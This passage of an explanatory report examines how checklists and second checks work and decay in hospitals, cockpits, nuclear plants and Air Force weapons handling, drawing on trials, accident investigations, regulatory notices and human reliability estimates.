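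Only eight of the 17 units understood that staff should go through the checklist while inserting the catheter, rather than use it to audit the procedure afterwards, and two always used it during insertion. Judged by checklist use alone, this looks like widespread box-ticking.

However, the researchers also saw consistently good handwashing, routine use of chlorhexidine and, in most units, full sterile drapes. Even the two units outside the programme knew and widely used the recommended practices. The checklist was therefore redundant for most units, and treating it as box-ticking probably did patients little harm.

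Some units did need it. A junior doctor described inserting catheters with only a pair of gloves because the consultant worked that way and allowed nothing else. Some units with high infection rates dismissed the figures as bad data. At the unit that the programme transformed, staff discovered their infection rate was far higher than they had thought, and a determined consultant used the checklist to change how they worked. At first he had senior nurses watch every insertion, including those by consultants, to show junior staff that the rules applied to everyone.

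The programme's official status helped some local leaders, who used it to ask for resources and to tell reluctant colleagues that good practice was now compulsory. Outside pressure was useful where respected senior staff believed in the programme, but elsewhere it encouraged box-ticking.

### BetterBirth: better care, but no fewer deaths

The BetterBirth trial tested WHO's Safe Childbirth Checklist in Uttar Pradesh, a poor and mostly rural Indian state. According to *Nurses' and auxiliary nurse midwives' adherence to essential birth practices*, the checklist covers 28 practices at four points: on admission, just before the woman pushes or has a caesarean, within an hour of the birth, and at discharge.

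Semrau, Hirschhorn, Gawande and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, matched 120 health facilities in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to receive the programme. The trial included 157,689 women, and the researchers learned the outcome for 99.7% of them.

Facilities received intensive support in using the checklist. Over eight months, nurses trained as coaches made an average of 42 day-long visits to each facility, twice a week at first and monthly by the end. They encouraged staff to use the list and helped them solve problems, while senior coaches worked with the facility's managers. Each facility also appointed a staff member to keep the work going. The programme supplied paper copies of the checklist but no other equipment, money or clinical training.

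Independent nurses watched births in 15 of the pairs of facilities. Two months after the programme began, birth attendants carried out 73% of the measured practices in the coached facilities and 42% in the others. So the checklist and coaching changed what staff did, which rules out the simplest form of box-ticking, where staff complete the checklist without changing their care.

The coaching made no detectable difference to patients. In the week after birth, 15.1% of mothers and babies in the coached facilities died or suffered serious harm, compared with 15.3% in the others (relative risk 0.99, interval 0.83 to 1.18). Much of the harm was illness that mothers reported by phone, but deaths alone did not differ significantly either. The interval only just includes the 15% reduction the researchers had hoped for.

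The gains also shrank after coaching stopped. Four months later, staff in the coached facilities carried out 62% of the practices, compared with 44% in the others. The share of women who got oxytocin, a drug that prevents heavy bleeding, soon after delivery fell from 79.5% to 53.9%. Checklist use fell much more, from 56.8% to 17.4% of births at admission and from 74.3% to 35.1% in the hour after birth.

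This is the clearest evidence of decline in any of the medical trials. Staff mostly stopped using the list, as in Addis Ababa, rather than filling it in without doing the checks. But their facilities kept 18 of their 31 percentage points of advantage over the other facilities, so some practices had become habits that did not depend on the form. Semrau and colleagues suggest that facilities may have run out of copies, or that staff felt they already knew the items.

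The decline can't explain why the programme failed to save lives. There was no difference in harm even among women who gave birth during the most intensive phase of coaching, when staff were following the practices most closely.

Semrau and colleagues firmly reject the conclusion that the practices are not worth doing, because evidence supports each one. They suggest adherence may not have risen far enough. Staff cleaned their hands properly in only 35% of births. They placed 79% of babies on the mother's skin but kept only 19% there for an hour, so a step that an observer could count as done was often incomplete. They measured blood pressure more often but did not give more magnesium sulfate, which prevents seizures in women with dangerously high readings.

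The blood pressure result is close to a pure case of an ineffective target, because measuring blood pressure does little good unless treatment follows. The programme neither taught staff to manage complications nor improved the hospitals to which they referred the sickest women. If those gaps were the main reasons women and babies died, even perfect use of the checklist would not have removed most of the danger.

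### CHECKLIST-ICU: better teamwork, but no fewer deaths

The Brazilian trial, CHECKLIST-ICU, tested a programme that included a daily checklist for all intensive-care patients. Cavalcanti, Bozza and colleagues (2015), in *A Cluster Randomised Trial of a Multifaceted Quality Improvement Intervention*, first collected data in 118 units, then randomly assigned the units to the programme or to usual care. Teams in the programme went through the checklist on daily rounds and agreed goals for each patient, and a clinician later reminded them of those goals. The list covered infections, blood clots, nutrition, pain relief, sedation and ventilator use, according to *Organizational factors associated with target sedation on the first 48 h*.

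Staff followed the programme well, and four of the seven care processes tracked improved. Ventilators delivered smaller, safer breaths more often, patients spent more days awake or lightly sedated, and staff used fewer central venous and urinary catheters. Measures of teamwork and safety climate also rose.

Among 6,761 patients, 32.9% died in hospital with the programme and 34.8% without it, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and for each unit's earlier death rate (odds ratio 1.02, interval 0.82 to 1.26). Applied to the 34.8% death rate, the interval runs from about four fewer deaths per 100 patients to about five more. Fierce Healthcare's *Quality improvement intervention with checklists failed to cut ICU mortality* reports that the programme did not reduce catheter infections or pneumonia either.

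In HealthManagement's *Study: Brazil QI Intervention Did Not Reduce Mortality*, Cavalcanti offers three explanations for the result. The programme changed care only modestly, most of the steps on the list have uncertain effects on mortality, and a period longer than six months might have achieved more. Only the last concerns how well staff had adopted the checklist. The other two suggest that the steps it targeted were ineffective, or at least too minor to affect deaths. Decay is an unlikely explanation because the trial was short and staff were still following the programme.

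*Empiric antibiotic, mechanical ventilation, and central venous catheter duration* (Weiss, Persell and colleagues, 2012) provides some evidence that inattentive checklist use matters in intensive care. At one hospital in the United States, someone prompted doctors about items on the daily checklist that they were overlooking. The prompted doctors' patients spent less time on antibiotics and ventilators and were less likely to die than those of unprompted doctors. But the Brazilian programme also included prompting and had no such effect across 118 units, so the single-hospital result may not apply widely.

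### Why infections are easier to reduce than deaths

Michigan's result looks very different from those of BetterBirth and CHECKLIST-ICU partly because the Michigan study measured a different kind of outcome. Catheter infections have a few known causes, and the five practices address most of them directly, but critically ill patients die for many reasons, most of which no checklist covers.

A rough calculation shows that a real benefit could be too small to detect in the death rate. If every patient had a catheter for seven days, about 5.4% would get an infection at Michigan's starting rate of 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days. Pronovost and colleagues' national figures imply that up to 35% of these infections are fatal, so up to 1.9% of patients would die of one. Cutting infections by 66% would therefore save at most about 1.2 patients in every 100. Among patients like those in Brazil, about 35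 in 100 of whom die, that is a relative fall of less than 4%, which CHECKLIST-ICU was far too small to detect.

In the surgical checklist, the antibiotic check resembles the Michigan practices, while the briefings depend on better teamwork. CHECKLIST-ICU shows that teamwork can improve without any visible effect on deaths. Researchers could therefore learn more about whether surgical teams are only ticking boxes from antibiotic timing and wound infection rates than from deaths.

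## How do flight crews come to skip checklists?

Surgery borrowed the checklist from aviation, where people usually trace its origin to a crash in October 1935. Boeing was demonstrating a new four-engine bomber, the Model 299, to the US Army at Wright Field in Ohio. An experienced Army test pilot was at the controls, but nobody had released the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked. The plane climbed steeply after takeoff, stalled and crashed, killing two of the crew. Army pilots responded by writing short checklists for takeoff, flight and landing, and the Army later bought thousands of the bombers as the B-17.

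Pilots had used checklists before then. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a study for NASA, mentions one from 1920 that included the advice "do not trust any altitude instrument". But a checklist does not always prevent the 1935 error. In 2014 two experienced pilots in Massachusetts also failed to release the gust lock, although that step was on their checklist.

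Federal rules require American airlines to provide an approved checklist and require crews to follow it. The usual paper checklist has no boxes to tick, so pilots answer aloud. The equivalent of box-ticking is giving the right answer without checking the switch. Investigators can sometimes detect this because recorders capture both the pilots' voices and the position of the controls.

### Two ways to run a checklist

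With a read-do list, one pilot reads out an item, the other sets the control and announces its new position, and they move on to the next item. Airlines use this method mostly for emergencies.

In the challenge-and-response method, the pilots first set the controls from memory, working around the panels in a fixed order called a flow. One pilot then reads out the most important items as challenges. Both are supposed to look at each control before the second pilot states its setting. For example, the answer to "landing gear" is "down, three green", because three green lights show that the wheels have locked in place.

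Challenge and response gives the crew a second chance to catch an omission, and a second person to notice it. Suppose a pilot forgets a switch on one flight in 100, and the checklist catches nine out of ten of these omissions, so the switch is wrong on one flight in 1,000. If the pilot answers from memory instead of looking, the check catches nothing and the rate goes back to one in 100, even though the exchange could sound the same on a voice recorder.

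### What observers saw in the cockpit

Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one American airline, without telling them what the study was about. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines.

Some crews recited the checklist from memory. At night, pilots took out the card but did not turn on a light to read it. Others touched the card without removing it from its slot. In some cockpits, the pilot reading the list never looked up to check the other's answers, and the other often answered immediately without checking the control. Several pilots read out a batch of items at once and got the answers back together. When a list was long, pilots tended to set the switches as they read, which turned the check into a read-do list and removed the second chance to catch a mistake.

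Several pilots answered every checklist item first and then looked over the panel to see whether they had been right. Degani and Wiener think these pilots sensed that the official check had become weak and added one of their own. But the added check depends on memory, and a radio call can easily interrupt it.

Degani and Wiener blame part of the problem on the lists themselves. Pilots on short routes may run through the checklists three to ten times a day, and one airline's DC-9 lists had 81 items between starting the engines and takeoff. Two airlines flying the same type of Boeing 757 required 50 items and 13 items for roughly the same phase. Managers and regulators also used the checklist as a "dumping site" for unrelated problems, which made pilots take it less seriously. Degani and Wiener describe the shortcuts crews took but did not count how often they took each one.

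Another NASA study, *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), counted how often crews deviated from their airline's procedures. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in on 60 flights at three airlines and tried to record every deviation, however minor. He recorded 899, an average of 15 per flight, with between one and 38 on each. Some were sensible, such as making a routine call late because air traffic control was talking.

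| Type of deviation | Number | Caught and corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using checklists | 194 | 28 (14%) |
| Monitoring the aircraft and the other pilot | 391 | 22 (6%) |
| Operating the aircraft | 314 | 111 (35%) |
| All | 899 | 161 (18%) |

In the most common checklist deviation, with 48 cases, crews skipped the flow, in which they set the controls from memory, and instead set each control as they read the list. In 43 cases a pilot answered without looking or before looking, or said a control was correctly set when it was not. Pilots left out items or gave incomplete answers in 42 cases, ran the checklist at a bad moment in 31, and recited it from memory in 17. In the remaining 13 a pilot forgot to call for the checklist, and the other pilot usually prompted them. Crews corrected only one of the 48 skipped flows, perhaps because nothing visible went wrong.

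Monitoring captains caught 28% of the flying first officer's deviations, while monitoring first officers caught only 12% of the captain's. In simulator studies that Dismukes and Berman cite, pilots most often said they had let an error pass because it seemed too minor to mention. First officers were also less willing to speak up when doing so would embarrass the captain, much like junior staff in operating rooms.

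Airline crews still did far better than the surgical teams that researchers have observed. One airline's checklists had 197 challenges and responses, and Dismukes and Berman put the error rate at well under 1% of opportunities, counting several possible errors for each item. With an average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight, the rate per challenge or response would be about 1.6%. The true rate was probably higher, because the crews knew Berman was watching, and he could see which way pilots turned their heads but not where they looked.

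Checklist deviations were also unevenly spread, with two or fewer on 31 flights and between three and 13 on the other 29. Crews that deviated more before takeoff also tended to deviate more afterwards (correlation 0.54), which suggests that some crews were habitually less careful. Crews on late flights did not deviate significantly more often, so time pressure does not seem to be the main cause.

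### Why an expert sees the expected setting

Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they had looked at a switch in the wrong position and seen it in the right one. A pilot might look at a flap lever set to zero and announce "flaps 5", because the lever had always been at 5 at that point in the checklist.

Dismukes and Berman offer an explanation they call "somewhat speculative". A pilot who answers a challenge has usually set or checked the same control moments earlier and has found it correct on hundreds of previous flights. The pilot can easily mistake a memory of one of those flights for a memory of this one. A hurried glance provides little new information, so the pilot sees what experience has led them to expect. After enough repetition the spoken answer also becomes automatic, and the pilot may give it without noticing that they haven't checked.

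Experience therefore makes pilots faster at the check and worse at noticing the rare exception. They also get almost no feedback when they fail to look, because the control is nearly always in the right position, so the habit of looking can erode unnoticed. This is the clearest account in the aviation research of how a check could decay. The process is plausible, but neither NASA study followed it over time.

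The crash of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 at Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988 fits the account closely. The crew took off without extending the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wings that add lift at low speed. The voice recorder captured the challenge "flaps" and the expected answer, "fifteen, fifteen, green light". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that less than a second separated the two, which left little time to look at anything.

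Pilots can more easily give a wrong answer to a checklist item that covers several controls. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a pilot who hears "Pressurization?", looks at one selector on a panel with six switches and two selectors, and replies "Set". On a Helios Airways flight from Cyprus in 2005, the pressurisation system was in manual mode instead of automatic. The pilots missed this in their preflight procedures and again on two checklists. They later misinterpreted the warning that the cabin was losing pressure and passed out from lack of oxygen. All 121 people on board died.

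### Northwest 255: a checklist that nobody started

Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed just after takeoff from Detroit in August 1987, killing 156 people. The flaps and slats were not extended, as at Dallas a year later. The Dallas crew gave a false answer when the checklist reached the flaps, but the Northwest crew never ran the taxi checklist, which included them.

Degani and Wiener use the NTSB's investigation to explain how competent pilots can skip a checklist. Crews often rely on something they see, such as a particular place at the airport, to remind them to start a checklist. Other Northwest pilots testified that they usually finished the taxi checklist within a minute or two of moving off. On this flight, new weather information and checks of aircraft and runway data interrupted the crew during those minutes. By the time the crew had dealt with them, the plane had passed the places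 where pilots normally began the list, so nothing in view reminded them of it.

Nobody read the checklist items out, so paying closer attention to each one would not have helped. The plane's alarm for pilots trying to take off without flaps also failed to sound.

### Bedford: a check that the crew habitually omitted

On the night of 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire, killing all seven people aboard. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) traces the accident to the gust lock, which the pilots had not released.

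The two pilots had about 11,000 and 18,500 hours of flying experience. The manual listed five checklists to complete before takeoff, but the voice recorder captured no mention of any in the 11 minutes between the passengers' boarding and the plane's arrival at the runway. One checklist included releasing the gust lock. The next included a flight-control check, which would have revealed that the lock was still engaged because a pilot has to move the elevators, ailerons and rudder as far as they will go in each direction.

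The pilots also missed later signs. The captain could not push the throttles to their usual position, but he engaged the automatic throttle and continued. When he tried to lift the nose, the controls would not move, and he said seven times that the lock was on. The plane could still have stopped on the pavement if the crew had abandoned the takeoff within about 11 seconds of his first remark, but they took about ten seconds to start braking and another four to reduce power.

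Data from an onboard recorder showed that the crew had failed to do a complete flight-control check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs. The NTSB concluded that they had knowingly made a habit of ignoring the procedure.

The usual oversight did not reveal the pilots' habit of skipping checklists before the crash. Both had completed refresher training eight months earlier, including 12 hours each in a simulator, but training can show only that pilots know a checklist, not that they use it on ordinary flights. In 2012 an outside auditor found that the operator met a voluntary safety standard, but observed no flights because none were scheduled during the visit.

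The investigation also contains a rare hint that a careful habit lapsed. A contract pilot who had flown with the captain two or three times several years earlier said that the captain did a complete flight-control check before each flight, although he did not go through the checklist item by item. If the pilot remembered correctly, the captain later stopped doing a check he used to do, though he may have been more careful on those flights because he was with an unfamiliar colleague.

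Before the day of the crash, the two pilots had flown all of the plane's 2014 hours together. Familiarity usually helps. Dismukes and Berman found that crews on their first day together made more deviations per flight than other crews (18.6 against 13.9). But two people who fly only with each other can develop the same bad habit, with nobody else in the cockpit to question it.

### How common are incomplete checks on business jets?

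The NTSB found no data on how often business aviation crews did the required flight-control checks, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. Crews did an incomplete check on 15.62% of flights and no valid check on 2.03%.

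The larger figure overstates the risk of another crash like the one at Bedford. A check counted as incomplete if the crew didn't move every required surface far enough in both directions. The G-IV's gust lock holds the elevators, ailerons and rudder in place at the same time, so even a partial check should reveal it. The 2% is closer to the share of flights on which a crew could miss locked controls.

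That 2% could mean that most crews forget the check on one flight in 50 or, if all the planes flew equally often, that the crews of about eight of the 379 planes never do it. These possibilities call for different remedies, but the NBAA published only combined figures. The sample also probably came from the more careful operators, since only about 1% of business aircraft operators had a programme for monitoring flight data.

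The monthly data show that compliance was poor but fairly stable, without the steady decline one would expect if crews were still becoming more careless. The check was incomplete or missing on 17.66% of flights from January 2013 until the NTSB published its final report in September 2015, and on 17.58% in the three months after that.

The Bedford crash seems to have had a temporary effect. The share of flights with no check averaged 2.80% before the accident and 1.47% after it, with a low of 0.91% in October 2014. By the end of 2015 it had returned to about 2%. However, part of the fall may be an artefact. In January 2013 the share with no check was unusually high (6.29%) and the share with an incomplete check was unusually low (11.36%), so the two combined were close to average. A change in which aircraft supplied data, or in how their sensors registered a check, could have produced that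 pattern.

### What aviation added to the checklist

Airliners back up the checklist with warnings that sound if a crew tries to take off with the flaps or other critical controls in the wrong position. Pilots have sent NASA's confidential reporting system many accounts of takeoffs they abandoned because of such a warning, so the warnings do catch errors that the checklist missed.

Warnings and physical safeguards can also fail at the same time as the crew. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) lists three crashes in which crews took off without the correct flap setting, at Detroit in 1987, Dallas in 1988 and Madrid in 2008. The warning did not work in any of them. The physical safeguard on the Bedford jet was also faulty. A mechanism linked to the gust lock should have limited the throttles to 6 degrees of movement, but when the NTSB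 tested nine other G-IVs, the throttles moved three to four times that far. The Federal Aviation Administration had approved the design from engineering drawings, without a test.

A reliable warning may also make pilots less careful. Crews are supposed to call out "1,000 feet to go" before the plane levels off, and a chime sounds at about the same point. Dismukes and Berman estimate that about a third of the time, crews missed this call or made it only after the chime. They suspect that pilots had come to depend on the chime, which won't sound if someone has entered the wrong altitude.

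Some aircraft have electronic checklists that sense the position of the controls. By 1990 the Airbus A320 displayed critical takeoff and landing items on a screen and cleared each one when the computer detected that the crew had completed it. An item that stays on the screen is harder to miss than one on a card, and the pilot can't clear it just by saying the right words. Degani and Wiener describe two experiments by Rouse and colleagues in which computer-based lists reduced errors, though crews in the second were slower with the computer than with paper. A computer can check the flap position, but it can't check things it can't measure, such as whether the pilots have discussed what they will do if an engine fails.

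Airline analysts also routinely check recordings of ordinary flights for patterns such as incomplete control checks, which is how the NBAA got its figures. Analysts reviewing the Gulfstream's recordings would have found the crew's habit long before Bedford. These data come from sensors, unlike Ontario's self-reported compliance figures.

Flight data can show that a lever moved but not whether anyone looked at it, so airlines also send observers on normal flights, in programmes called Line Operations Safety Audits. Klinect and colleagues (1999), cited by Dismukes and Berman, reported on 314 such flights at three airlines and classed 54% of the errors as intentional noncompliance. Dismukes and Berman recorded similar behaviour but seldom tried to judge intent, because a captain who doesn't call for a checklist may have forgotten it or may habitually leave it to the first officer.

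### How much does the checklist itself prevent?

Nobody has run a trial that isolates the effect of cockpit checklists on accidents. Airlines would not agree to fly passengers without them, and fatal accidents are so rare that a trial would need an enormous number of flights. Flying has become safer since checklists were introduced, but engines, warning systems, training and air traffic control have also improved.

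Accident records are of limited use for judging how well checklists work, because they mainly show the failures. Dismukes and Berman (2008) counted 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist did not catch the omission. To estimate the benefit of checklists, researchers would also need to know how often they had caught such omissions, but those flights normally land safely and are not investigated. Berman saw at least one such case, in which a captain discovered through the approach checklist that he had not tuned his navigation radio.

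Skipping a check rarely has visible consequences. Dismukes and Berman analyzed 31 of the flights in their study more closely and found that 89% of deviations had no discernible effect beyond weakening a safeguard, while 9% put the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as the wrong speed or a badly configured system. Accidents usually require several failures at once, so an airline could let its checks deteriorate for years before its accident rate rose.

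Researchers can measure the benefit of checklists more safely in simulators, where they can set a switch wrongly on purpose and see which crews find it. The experiments by Rouse and colleagues compared computer-based checklists with paper ones, so they measured the benefit of a better checklist rather than of having one at all.

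## What do nuclear operations show about procedures and second signatures?

Nuclear plants depend on written procedures even more than airlines do. A pilot normally sets the controls from memory and then uses the checklist to catch omissions, while an operator testing a safety pump follows the written procedure while doing the test. Whoever does each step initials it, and often a second person checks the step and initials it too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, can punish a worker who knowingly signs for something that did not happen.

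### How operators use a procedure

The US Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the country's nuclear weapons sites and many of its laboratories, teaches workers in its *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) to carry out every step of a procedure as written and in order. The handbook also teaches them to mark their place, typically by circling a step's number before starting it and drawing a slash through it when it is done, so that they know where to resume if an alarm or a phone call interrupts the job.

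Workers must stop and tell a supervisor if a step does not fit the situation, for example because the valve it names is missing. Someone then corrects the procedure before the job continues. Otherwise, people quietly work around the bad step, and the signed page no longer matches what they do.

Nuclear plants use two main kinds of second check. In one, concurrent verification, two people go to the equipment together, each identifies the right component, and they agree on the action before one takes it while the other watches. This suits actions that could do immediate harm, such as disconnecting a wire that might shut down critical equipment. It also suits valves that have to stay partly open, because a later checker might have to move the valve to find out its position. Challenge and response in a cockpit is similar, since both pilots look at the same control together.

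In independent verification, a second person checks the equipment later and alone, without relying on the first. If an operator has closed the wrong valve, a colleague who follows the operator to it will probably confirm that it is closed and miss that it is the wrong one. A colleague who locates the valve alone from the paperwork is more likely to notice the mistake. The drawback is that the error remains until the second check.

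### Three Mile Island's closed valves

The worst accident at an American nuclear plant began on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when the pumps that normally fed water to the steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started automatically, but two valves between them and the steam generators were closed. Atomic Insights' *Sabotage may have started Three Mile Island accident*, a blog post with an unproven theory about who closed the valves, gives the usual timeline, in which the operators saw the pumps running, assumed that water was flowing, and took eight minutes to notice the closed valves and open them.

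Staff had closed the valves two days earlier for a routine test, and the procedure required them to reopen the valves afterward. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) could not establish whether they forgot or whether someone closed the valves again later. Either way, completing the test did not guarantee that the valves would be open when the plant needed them. Operators testified that a maintenance tag hid one of the valves' indicator lights, and the control room had no systematic check of valve positions at shift changes. The commission did not blame the eight minutes without this water for the reactor damage, which came mainly from a different valve that stuck open, but the delay added to the operators' confusion.

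In 1980 the NRC told plants to have a second qualified person verify that safety equipment was correctly set when it returned to service, unless a test could prove it. In *Information Notice No. 84-51* (1984), the agency complained that errors in setting this equipment were still happening "at an excessive rate". Inspectors had found plants that defined independent verification poorly, and procedures that did not make clear what staff had to complete before signing.

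The notice describes several failures, and a second signature would not have helped with all of them:

- At Rancho Seco in California, operators ran the reactor in 1982 without knowing that an emergency diesel generator had been out of action for 29 hours and, later that month, an emergency cooling pump for 66. Staff had been filling in the log for both machines without making sure that the entries were accurate.
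- At Arkansas Nuclear One, three quarterly battery tests in a row found readings outside the limits, and nobody corrected them. The procedure listed the limits but did not identify them as pass-or-fail values. Staff did the check and recorded the result, but the procedure was vague about what to do next.
- At Turkey Point in Florida, an operator hung safety tags on the wrong steam valves in 1983. Those valves were closed, which disabled two of the plant's three steam-driven emergency feedwater pumps while the third was out for maintenance. The same operator noticed the mistake five days later.

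The NRC said that proper independent verification could have prevented many of these events. It rejected the objection that second checks take too long and imply a lack of confidence in operators, because even the best operators sometimes make mistakes. But the agency was defending its own rule, and its list of failures doesn't include the errors that second checkers caught.

### Rounds that operators signed for but did not walk

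Operators also walk through the plant on regular rounds to inspect equipment and read gauges. On 1 March 1992 a shift superintendent at Seabrook in New Hampshire compared one operator's log with the computer records of the plant's card-operated doors. The operator had written "SAT", for satisfactory, against areas he had never entered. In *Information Notice No. 92-30* (1992), the NRC reported that managers had found similar false entries at Millstone in Connecticut and Oyster Creek in New Jersey. Checks at Haddam Neck, also in Connecticut, had found none. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, two technicians had invented the data for a test of the system that shuts down the reactor.

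The NRC then sent inspectors to compare logs with door records across the industry. In *Verification of Plant Records* (1993), it reported at least one discrepancy at about 30 of the roughly 70 sites in the country at the time. This shows that false entries were widespread, but not how often operators skipped a round, because a site with one false entry counts the same as a site with hundreds. The NRC also warned that plants differed in how many of their doors kept computer records and in how many logs they examined.

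Operators signed for several reasons, and dishonesty was only one of them. Some believed that a signature meant only that somebody had done the round. Where a shift required several rounds, some plants found that operators did the first rigorously and the second much less formally. Their practice decayed within a single working day, even though they had just shown that they knew how to do the round properly. At one plant, managers worked out that nobody could complete the rounds in the time allowed, partly because operators had to keep changing in and out of protective clothing, so an accurate log would have been incomplete every shift.

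Plants dismissed some of the workers and suspended others. The NRC issued violation notices without fines and warned that future cases could lead to action against individuals.

Nuclear plant workers continued to falsify records. In 2016 the NRC settled a case at Waterford 3 in Louisiana, where seven people had deliberately skipped hourly fire patrols and falsified the logs, and a supervisor had deliberately failed to act. Plants use these patrols to compensate for weakened fire protection, so a skipped patrol can leave an area without either safeguard. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2021 includes a proposed $150,000 fine at Turkey Point, partly because three mechanics had falsified inspection records for a safety valve. The agency also proposed fining Entergy, Waterford's operator, $150,000 for violations that included incomplete operator rounds.

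So even the threat of punishment did not make signatures fully reliable. Enforcement cases can't show whether the problem grew or shrank, because the number of cases depends partly on how hard managers and inspectors look. Managers could check the logs against door records, which the signer could not easily alter. Ontario's hospitals never had to check their checklist figures against a record of that kind. But a door record shows only that someone entered a room, so an operator who walked through without looking at a gauge would pass the check.

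### Six warheads that nobody missed

The US Air Force also has strict required checks for handling nuclear weapons, and in August 2007 several of them failed in a row. Crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota were loading cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber for transfer to Barksdale in Louisiana. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, they were supposed to replace the nuclear warheads with dummies first, but the six missiles on one of the two pylons (racks under the wings) still had nuclear warheads. For 36 hours nobody noticed the warheads were missing, until workers in Louisiana prepared to move them into storage.

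A U.S. Air Force investigation confirmed that the transfer broke its safety rules. According to the service's public account, staff in the storage area did not inspect all the missiles before releasing them, and the crew that collected the pylons did not verify what was on them. The driver called a control centre, whose staff did not check the pylon against their records. Before takeoff, the bomber's navigator inspected only one pylon, the one holding the dummies. Any of these people could have found the warheads by looking, but each could also assume that someone earlier had looked.

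Investigators blamed a long decline. The *Phase I Report* of the Pentagon's Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management describes a "serious erosion" of focus, expertise and discipline in the Air Force's nuclear work. General Larry Welch, who led a separate review, told senators that the inspections meant to reveal such problems had shrunk in scope until they no longer showed whether units were ready, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* reports. These judgements were made in hindsight after a scandal, so they are weaker evidence of decay than BetterBirth's repeated observations, but they come from people who examined the organisation closely.

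### What a checklist and a checker are worth

To estimate the risk of an accident, nuclear engineers need a figure for how often people make each kind of error. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, written at Sandia Laboratories for the NRC, was the standard source for decades. The draft came out in 1980 and the final version in 1983. The table gives some of the final version's central estimates.

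| Situation | Estimated chance of failure |
| --- | --- |
| Leaving out an item, long list (over ten items), ticking each step as it is done | 0.3% |
| Leaving out an item, long list, with no tick boxes or with boxes used wrongly | 1% |
| Leaving out an item when a written procedure exists but nobody uses it | 5% |
| Failing to use a checklist properly | 50% |
| Checker misses someone else's error in a routine task, using written material | 10% |
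| The same, without written material | 20% |
| Checker takes an active part, for example by making a special measurement | 1% |
| Person checks equipment on which their own safety depends | 0.1% |
| Second checker misses an error in a routine task | 50% |

Using a checklist properly means reading one item, doing it and ticking it before reading the next. Swain and Guttmann assumed that people would fail to do this half the time, so they expected something like box-ticking from the start. By their figures, a worker leaves out 5 items in 100 without the procedure, 1 in 100 with a long list used badly, and 0.3 in 100 with the same list used well. Careless use therefore preserves about 85% of the benefit.

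Most of these numbers are informed judgements. Swain and Guttmann had few records of errors in nuclear plants, so they used limited data from comparable work to estimate how often people leave out items. The rates for checkers and the levels of dependence described below come mainly from their expert opinion. They gave wide ranges for the estimates, such as 2% to 50% for a routine checker, whose estimated rate is 10%. The figures are more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting how many errors a particular plant will have.

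### Why two signatures are worth less than two checks

Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of errors. If they are independent, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of errors. But the second checker may trust the first, look in the same wrong place or share the same mistaken idea of what the equipment should look like. The handbook calls this dependence and divides it into five levels. Each level has a formula for the second checker's miss rate once the first has missed the error, where *N* is the second checker's miss rate when working alone.

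| Dependence | Second checker's miss rate | With *N* = 0.1 | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | *N* | 10% | 1.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

If each checker working alone misses 10% of errors, then under high dependence the second checker misses (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 55% of the errors the first one missed, and the pair misses 0.1 × 0.55 = 5.5% of all errors. Of every ten errors the first checker misses, an independent colleague would catch nine, but a highly dependent one catches four or five.

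Dependence between checks weakens long chains more than short ones. Five independent checks that each miss 10% of errors would let through one error in 100,000. If each check after the first is highly dependent on the one before, the figure is 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about one in 110. The real miss rates at Minot are unknown, but the calculation shows how a safeguard that looks nearly perfect when its checks are assumed independent could fail within the working life of one base. Swain and Guttmann gave no credit for more than two checkers in a routine task, for much the same reason.

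The formula also assumes that the first checker works just as carefully when someone else will check afterwards. If the first checker relaxes and misses 20% of errors instead of 10%, a highly dependent second checker misses 55% of those. Together they miss 11% of errors, slightly more than the 10% missed by one careful person working alone.

Analysts still have to choose the level of dependence largely by judgement. In 2021 the NRC published a newer model based on behavioural and cognitive science, in which analysts work out how the failure of one action changes the conditions for the next.

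### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals use second signatures too, and many require a second nurse to check the dose when a child is given certain medicines. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, measured how independent these checks are. Observers followed 298 nurses in an Australian children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know how a dose had been checked compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

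The hospital's policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses completed one for 93.5% of them, a rate that would have earned an excellent score in a compliance audit. But the check was independent for only 36 doses (1.0%). For the other 92.5%, it was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by announcing the answer before the second had worked it out.

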